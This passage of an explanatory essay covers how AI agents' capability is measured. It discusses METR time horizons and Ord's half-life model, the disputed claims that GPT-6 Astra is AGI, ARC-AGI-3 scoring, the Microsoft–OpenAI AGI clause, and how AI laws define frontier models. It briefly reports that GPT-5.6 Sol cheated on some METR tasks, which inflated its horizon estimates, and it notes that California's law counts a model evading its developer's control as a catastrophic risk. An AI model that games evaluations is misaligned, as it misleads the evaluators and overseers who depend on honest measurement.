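Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β determines how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. These times are how long the tasks take a human, and the agent may finish much sooner.

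METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days, compared with 207 for the 50% horizon. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March, it corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

METR acknowledges that its tasks can all be scored automatically, involve no other agents, and place few limits on resources. When its researchers read failed runs, they found that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for relevant information themselves. Much office work presents the same difficulties, so an agent's horizon in an ordinary job could be much shorter than on METR's tasks.

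By 2026 the suite was also becoming too easy. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the range tested, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a further problem because the model cheated on some of the tasks. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. Counting cheated runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider the results robust. Anyone who quotes a horizon for such a model therefore has to give the scoring rule as well.

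### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation of METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This is the formula for independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. The agent's success rate would then fall with task length as radioactivity falls with time, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life.

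In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, which explains why an agent that can do one day's work may be unable to do two. If it has an even chance of getting through each day's work, it has only a one in four chance of completing both days.

It also predicts that, for any agent, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, should divide the horizon by ten. When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data.

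Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's model much worse. On METR's original suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, as Ord's model assumes, the 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half. The table compares Ord's model with a METR-style curve drawn through the two published horizons.

| Chance of success | Length of task with a constant failure rate | Length of task on METR's type of curve |
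|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 80% | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 11 hours | 52 hours |

Claude Opus 4.5 fails more often on short tasks and less often on very long ones than Ord's model predicts. Both curves should be read cautiously, because the 99% horizons in the table, four minutes and seven seconds, are not measurements. METR said in 2025 that it had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95% success. Someone who needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 can't use its 50% horizon to decide which tasks to give it.

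### What the mismatch can mean

One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. An agent might be most likely to fail while it is working out what the task requires, and do better once it has a sound plan. Ord came to accept this view, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The hazard rate is the risk, at each moment, that an agent that has not yet failed will fail.

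The same curve can arise even if the risk is constant within every task, as long as some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on 30% of tasks and ten hours on the other 70%. Its overall success rate is then about 80% on 27-minute tasks and 50% on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, which almost exactly matches the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Long tasks seem less risky per minute because the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, so most of its successes are on easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

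In the preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's curve can't show which explanation is right. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve whether the risk within each task was falling, constant or rising. More data of the same kind would make the curve more precise but wouldn't settle the question.

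Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure is constant. If it is, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on an equally risky two-hour task, since the agent faces two hours of risk either way. The horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four should therefore be a quarter of the horizon for succeeding in one, even if the suite mixes easy and hard tasks. Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao cites, found that the four-run horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 on average. This suggests that the risk rises during a task, which is the opposite of Ord's later view.

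Zhao's own analysis suggests the same for the five leading models in METR's original data, including Claude Opus 4.5. In the newer data, the evidence disappears when the analysis is limited to tasks that METR timed people doing. The method also assumes that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard cases as short ones, and that repeated runs don't fail together because of an outside problem such as a server fault. Zhao acknowledges that the data can't confirm either assumption.

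Even if the result holds, it could have two explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as a task goes on, as the models in the addition task did when they saw their own mistakes. Or a two-hour task may be more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-hour task, because human time is a loose measure of difficulty for machines. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at different lengths, and METR's suite does not include such tests.

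Ord's model is therefore more useful as a baseline than as a law. It roughly fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet but, for reasons that are still unknown, did not fit Claude Opus 4.5. One number is therefore not enough to describe how an agent's reliability changes with task length.

### What human-hours measure

Human working time is a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that one agent's 50% horizon is twice another's. It doesn't follow that the first agent is twice as capable, even at software. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4.9 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 50% success (289 minutes against 59), but only 1.8 times as long at 80% success (27 minutes against 15). A single amount of ability could not be both 4.9 and 1.8 times another. The ratio would be the same at every success rate only if the two agents' curves had the same shape.

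The ratio also depends on the family of tasks. Ord notes that AI systems can't do some spatial tasks that take people only moments, while machines can quickly do rote mathematics that would take a person an extremely long time. At one move per second, a person would need 12 days without sleep to finish the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi that Meyerson and colleagues' system solved. That system would have an enormous horizon if measured on such puzzles but might have none on spatial tasks.

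A time horizon is thus a ratio measure of something much narrower than intelligence. It is the time skilled people take to complete tasks from one family that a particular agent, using a given harness and scoring rule, completes at a chosen success rate. This is useful to someone with similar tasks to delegate.

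## Testing a claim that AGI has arrived

A claim that AGI has arrived covers a much wider range of tasks than a time horizon, which covers only one family. To test such a claim fairly, a tester fixes the definition, the comparator, the task distribution and the resource budget, keeps the tasks hidden, says beforehand what result would refute the claim, and reports failures as well as averages. Skipping any of these steps leaves recognisable signs, many of which appeared in September 2026, when two executives said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

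### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman said that Astra might be the model that marked the arrival of AGI, and he finished with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*), but he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). In an interview recorded before the announcement, he was less specific, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

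On 6 September Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplied the chips used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He also promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Huang's commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make his claim false.

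### Fixing what the claim means

Without a fixed definition, one person can announce AGI several times for different reasons. Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman earlier in 2026 that AGI was here. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he said the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero. TechSpot (2026) notes that he based the earlier announcement on the popularity of AI agents and the September one on Astra.

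Besides the definition in its charter, OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans this meant, what the systems were smarter at, and what tools they could use. Other definitions are too loose to be a useful test. The investment firm Sequoia defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out", according to the blog post *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*. This definition doesn't specify how many things or how difficult they must be, so almost any useful program could qualify.

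When no one specifies whom the system is being compared with, the standard can shift from an ordinary adult to a leading expert. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He meant this partly as a criticism, but a system that could do everything an experienced AI researcher can would be well above the median adult.

Critics can raise the standard too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed as a test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that Marcus had helped develop the definition in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, and that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The second objection is fair for tasks such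 as making Nobel-calibre discoveries, which hardly any person could do. But Marcus and Brundage published their list before the Hendrycks paper came out, so Marcus did not invent a harder test in response to Astra.

A missing task distribution lets a company emphasise the tests that went best. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* highlights scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The AGI Society also lists less impressive results that OpenAI reported:

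- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use;
- 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam;
- 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0;
- 41.4% on AutomationBench.

An overall score could therefore be high or moderate, depending on how the results are weighted. These percentages also do not show whether Astra is better than people, unless people have taken the same tests under comparable conditions.

The resource budget should state the time, money, attempts and tools allowed, and which model is taking the test. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. If the proof is correct, it is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have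 found the proof.

### Hidden tasks, refuting results and failures

If developers know the tasks in advance, they can train a model on them or on close copies. An answer can reveal this if it includes details that were not in the prompt. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think took an earlier ARC test, it correctly named the colours that the test's numbers represent, although the prompt did not mention colours. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen ARC data in training.

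A sharp drop on new tasks is another sign. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with a few public ARC-AGI-3 games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on a different game. The harness added useful strategies for some games without making the model much better at games in general.

Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived should say beforehand what result would make them withdraw the claim. Otherwise they can dismiss every failure as a detail while still counting every success as support. Brockman came close to offering such a criterion earlier in 2026, when he said he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to remain uneven but to have a minimum level of ability that would let it do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, R&D World reports.

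To test the claim properly, a tester could, for example, collect computer tasks that nine out of ten office workers complete, and agree that the claim fails if Astra completes fewer than 95% of them. In September, Brockman connected the "AGI era" with computer use, according to Fortune (2026). Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 raises doubts about whether it meets the minimum he described, but testers would need to know how hard the test is for ordinary workers before the result could refute the claim.

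Even with a good set of tasks, an average score can hide a gap in a system's abilities. A system that scores 99% might fail 1% of the tasks of every kind, or it might fail every task of one kind that makes up 1% of the test. Testers should therefore publish results for each kind of task and say whether the same failures recur. Otherwise, the company can quote its averages and critics can collect strange mistakes, but nobody will know how common those mistakes are.

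### How ARC-AGI-3 works

On the day of the launch, Brockman wrote that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning scores had almost reached the maximum. *ARC-AGI-3* follows most of the procedure, so it is unusually useful for judging Astra, but it covers only one kind of task.

Its tasks are small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use a few keys or click on a cell, and the game waits for each move. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. As in Chollet's earlier ARC tests, players need no language or learned knowledge. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

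There are 25 public games for demonstration. The foundation uses another 55 semi-private games to test commercial models through their developers' servers, with a small risk that the games leak. It reserves a further 55 fully private games for its competition. Both hidden sets are harder than the public one and involve a wider range of rules, which should limit how much practising on the public games helps.

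The score measures how few actions a player needs, and squares the result to penalise inefficient play:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)².

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model takes 20, it scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and levels that the model doesn't finish score zero. Credit for beating the baseline is capped. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for a long time before each move without lowering its score.

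The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it could include a game if only two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up do not lower the standard. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the test was hard, but the way the foundation chose the games and the baseline would put the average tester below 100% in any case.

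### Astra's two scores

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on the semi-private games.

The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which gives models from different companies the same simple interface. A model's thinking carries forward only through its notes, and it has to choose what to write in them, so the score measures how well it plays while managing its own notes. Astra developed a shorthand for recording its position, what it was carrying, which way it was facing and the moves it planned next.

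The 99.9% score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI built for its models. The harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of dropping their oldest parts. The score therefore measures the model together with these memory features.

This arrangement followed a dispute in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI complained that the test discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The test also removed the oldest messages once the record became too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used the same standard settings for every provider to keep comparisons fair.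 In September, ARC Prize began reporting both kinds of result.

Both sides have a reasonable argument. A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so it seems odd to deny a model that memory. The Provider Adapter's features are also general ones that OpenAI uses in its own products, and nobody wrote them to solve these games. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with its own notes, and a shared interface makes it easier to compare models.

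Astra's score depended more on the harness than on how long the model reasoned. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 percentage points more than its best result on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also criticises people who compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two scores came from different conditions. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still large.

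The headline is overstated, however. Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's July experiment but scored only 38.3%, even though the public games are easier. The harness and the better model both contributed to the 99.9% score.

A score of 62.7% also doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games. It could have finished every level but used about 26% more actions than the baseline on each one, or matched the baseline on some levels and failed the rest. Someone who wants to know whether Astra has a serious gap in its abilities needs the completion rates as well.

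With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it cost more than the human testers. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It believes Astra is meaningful progress towards this but is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and players can learn the rules by trying things out. Much of human life is less orderly. For example, a new manager may have to decide what a project is for, persuade colleagues who disagree about it, and wait months to find out whether the decision was right.

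ARC Prize had also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. A system that can't learn the benchmark's games probably can't learn every skill that people can, but a system that learns them may still fail at other tasks. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games with the Standard harness, so Astra's 62.7% is another reason not to call it AGI, though ARC Prize mainly cites the benchmark's limited scope.

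ARC Prize plans harder benchmarks, which some people will see as moving the goalposts. A new test is legitimate if the definition of AGI stays the same and the old test covered only part of it. But someone who keeps making new tests can always put off concluding that AGI has arrived, so ARC Prize would strengthen its position by saying which results, taken together, would be enough.

### Astra under the main definitions

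The AGI Society tried a broader evaluation on 10 September. It compared Astra with decades of proposed tests, including Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in written conversation. Another was the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. It found evidence on several dimensions of intelligence but said that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others. For the imitation game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Without a generally accepted test, a reader needs a separate verdict for each definition:

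| Definition of AGI | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: an open-ended range of things one can ask a model to do | Handles requests in mathematics, programming, science and computer use | Met, but earlier language models met it too |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Mixed scores on office and computer tasks, which don't show what share of paid work it does better | Unsettled |
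| OpenAI's other wording: "generally smarter than humans" | Many high scores, but no stated tasks or human comparator | Impossible to judge as worded |
| Morris and colleagues: at least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Very strong in mathematics; the headline scores don't give percentiles of skilled adults across most work | Unsettled |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57%, but that result predates Astra | Unsettled; long-term memory is a likely obstacle |
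| Burnell and colleagues: a profile of ten faculties | Relevant results on some faculties, but the framework has no pass mark | No yes-or-no verdict |
| Chollet and ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Beats the human baseline for actions in unfamiliar games, with the Provider Adapter | Strong evidence for one kind of task; unsettled overall |
| Bennett: adapts as generally as a human scientist | Helped improve a mathematical result about prime numbers, which is only part of a scientist's work | Unsettled |

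Older models already satisfied the most permissive definition in the table, so that definition does not support the claim that AGI arrived with Astra. Supporting the claim would require a definition that Astra meets and earlier models do not. ARC-AGI-3 provides evidence of a large improvement over earlier models, but only in learning unfamiliar games. The evidence also does not show that Astra fails most of the other definitions.

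### The claim in Nature and Feser's reply

In early 2026, months before Astra's release, four academics including the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. They said that a generally intelligent system needs enough breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has. They proposed judging machines by behaviour, as we judge other people, using a "cascade of evidence" with three levels: conversation and basic reasoning, expert-level problems in many fields, and superhuman achievements. They thought that current models had already reached the first two levels and that general intelligence did not require the third.

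Part of the evidence for the claim was the Turing test. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people spent five minutes talking to both GPT-4.5 and another person and then guessed which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona. This is good evidence that it could imitate a person in a short conversation, but five minutes is too short to show whether it could learn a job or finish a long project.

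The philosopher Edward Feser replied that the academics had no serious definition of intelligence and so could not explain how to detect it. In the passage that *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes, he says that their cascade of evidence amounts to "a stale appeal to the Turing test". His main objection is that this test can't distinguish genuine intelligence from a clever simulation, because it concerns only what would lead us to judge a machine intelligent.

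Feser is right that behaviour can't settle every question about a mind, so anyone who thinks intelligence requires real understanding as well as ability needs another kind of argument. But most of the definitions in the table concern what a system can do. Unlike a simulated storm, which doesn't make anybody wet, a simulated calculation still gives the right answer. If AGI means doing a range of tasks as well as a person, a simulation that does them all that well qualifies.

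His complaint about definitions is more damaging to the *Nature* argument. "Sufficient" breadth and depth has no fixed threshold, so the academics' verdict depends on how much they think is enough. They could strengthen their case by saying which failures would change their minds. The blog post that quotes Feser goes further, arguing that software can't be intelligent because it only follows code. That would rule out any program, however capable, so Astra's results couldn't affect the argument.

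### Whether odd failures refute generality

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubts that Astra has matched all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities, but not the claim that it meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which refers only to most economically valuable work.

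Marcus gave examples of such failures before Astra's release, including models that mislabelled the parts of an elephant or drew five hands when asked for three. He thinks these mistakes all happen because the models have trouble with things unlike those in their training. If he is right, a high average on familiar tasks makes a model seem more general than it is.

The ARC Prize Foundation argues similarly in *ARC-AGI-3*, published before Astra's release, that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject, whereas human reasoning does not. This overstates the difference, because human reasoning also depends on subject matter. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most choose wrongly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most choose correctly when a rule with the same logic is about the legal drinking age. This dependence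 on subject matter is not usually taken to mean that people lack general intelligence.

An odd failure matters more when it affects many tasks. A model that can't label an elephant could still be an excellent accountant, but one that can't remember last week's decisions would struggle in most jobs. Part of a failure can also come from the setup, as Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Testers could change a task's wording and appearance, check whether the model still fails, and then estimate what share of the chosen task distribution the weakness affects.

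Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against the strongest version of Marcus's view, because Astra learned hidden games that differ from the public ones. The results don't show that it can adapt equally well outside games, or that OpenAI's training included nothing similar. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's term "strange intelligence" still plausibly describes a system that learns unfamiliar games better than most people but makes mistakes a child wouldn't make.

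### Whether disagreement makes the concept empty

Johnson thinks AGI has no definition or measurement stable enough to judge whether Astra qualifies. Altman, whose company builds AI systems, has called the term "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports, though he also said that AGI was "sort of" here.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offers another explanation, comparing the search for AGI to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York can choose the right road without knowing exactly where the Bay Area begins. As the car gets close, the passengers may start arguing about whether they have arrived. The Bay Area exists even though it has no sharp boundary, and the argument is a sign that they are near it.

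This explains an important part of the disagreement, since people readily agreed about clear cases such as pocket calculators. It also fits what Brockman told Stratechery, which was that OpenAI had once expected a single point that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

But the comparison assumes that people mean roughly the same thing by AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived several years ago, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the survey's much stricter standard to be met only in 2050. Feser might still deny that AGI had arrived even if a machine met both standards. Better AI systems won't by themselves make these people agree on what counts as AGI.

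Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived can also come from companies' desire for money and publicity. Walsh suggested that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Companies could have this incentive even if AGI were far away, so a rise in arguments about AGI is only weak evidence that it is near. The evidence would be stronger if systems met one demanding definition after another, under conditions fixed in advance, while the remaining disputes narrowed to borderline cases. People who can't agree on whether AGI has arrived can still check whether a system meets a more precise definition.

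## Writing AGI or superintelligence into contracts and laws

Contracts and laws need more precise definitions than public arguments do, because the meaning of a word can determine whether someone loses money or pays a penalty. For several years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Legislators have had to choose between writing "AGI" or "superintelligence" into a statute and regulating something easier to measure.

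### What a legal trigger needs

A legal trigger is a condition that changes people's rights or duties when it is met. The people affected need notice, meaning they can work out beforehand whether it applies to them. American courts can strike down a criminal law as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The condition must also be measurable, and a person or body must have the authority to decide whether it has been met when the parties disagree.

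It should also be hard to game. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, economists have found an unusually large number of firms with 49.

The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds are paid to take on part of the cost of a rare disaster, such as a hurricane. The early agreements were opaque, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders disputed for five years what their agreement covered. The market has since moved towards triggers that are easier to observe, such as wind speed at a named weather station.

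But a slow storm can flood a city without reaching the agreed wind speed. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. It also affects proxy thresholds in AI rules, which use a measurable quantity such as training compute or company revenue in place of a capability that is hard to define.

### What AGI triggered in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. The contract between the two companies became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter has the same definition but refers to "systems" in the plural, so a collection of specialised programs presumably would not have counted under the contract. The word "most" is as vague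 in the contract as it is in the charter.

VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that an AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", which covered only earlier technology. The six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had attained AGI.

The contract therefore let OpenAI's board decide whether AGI had been reached, although OpenAI's commercial arm stood to gain from that decision. The board was given this power because it had a charitable mission. Even so, Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025), which describes the power as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights.

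### The $100 billion test

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted a financial test for AGI in 2023. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes this definition from a December 2024 report by The Information, which was based on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

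The test makes most sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology was capable of paying them back.

The test was also harder to apply than it appeared. An accountant can check whether a company has earned $100 billion, but judging whether its systems could earn that much requires a forecast. Careful analysts could disagree by tens of billions of dollars about the same product.

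The amount may not have been fixed either. California Insider reports trial evidence about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which gave a target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment. From 2025, the target was to rise by 20% a year, plus adjustments for inflation, until Microsoft had received it. The 20% increases alone would double the target in about four years. If the AGI test followed what OpenAI owed its investors, a system that qualified in 2025 could have fallen far short in 2029, even if it performed just as well.

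### From an expert panel to fixed dates

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, which OpenAI could previously make alone (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft also secured rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so a declaration would no longer end its access to the technology.

AGI still mattered for other rights. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced funding and a partnership with Amazon, a joint statement that OpenAI (2026) published confirmed that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later, the companies announced new terms, which OpenAI (2026) also published:

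| Right or duty | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's right to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Selling access to OpenAI's models for use in other software | Only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
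| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The panel solved the problem of one party judging its own case, but it could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. The parties to a private contract don't owe outsiders that information, but without it nobody outside could tell whether the panel would apply the 2019 wording, the profit test or something else.

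The October agreement also used computing power as a proxy for AGI. Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI said only that these limits were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

The April announcement does not mention AGI. It describes the revenue payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause was dead. The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) added that there was no longer a panel or any duty to announce AGI. Brockman supported this reading at the September briefing on GPT-6 Astra, where he told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger,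 according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

Fixed dates let both sides know in advance when terms will end, and neither side can bring the 2030 date forward by announcing AGI. But the original clause was also meant to serve the public by keeping a very powerful technology outside ordinary commercial terms, which a fixed date can't do. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft's licence will continue for another four years, however capable the system is.

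A legal document can also mention AGI without making anything depend on its arrival. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and Musk's lawsuit alleged that the company had violated that mission. The Information reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and stopped both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks. The question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, which a court can decide without deciding whether AGI exists.

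### What the legal texts define

Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated a bad definition of AGI twice in six months, an option a legislature doesn't have. The main AI laws avoid being stuck with a bad definition by not using the term AGI. The table compares these laws with a bill and two documents that have no legal force.

| Text | Term | Comparison with people | What brings a system or company under it |
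|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose AI model | None | Generality, with stricter duties presumed above 10^25 training operations |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Frontier model | None | More than 10^26 training operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Frontier model | None | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or distillation from such a model for over $5 million |
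| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Artificial superintelligence | Matches or exceeds people in most domains | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all people on essentially all cognitive tasks | It is a petition and binds nobody |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026) | Super intelligence | Not needed for the reported commitments | A company's signature |

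The EU Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. Many modest language models qualify, since the definition doesn't require them to be as good as a person at anything. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested a rough test of 10^23 training operations plus the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used more operations than that, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

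The Act's stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which depends on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model meets it if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold based on evidence such as its benchmark results and number of users.

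SB 53 sets a firmer threshold for a frontier model, which must be trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It must also be a "foundation model", which among other things means its developers designed it for "generality of output". Large developers have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law describes these risks by their results, as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so in one of several listed ways, which include giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control.

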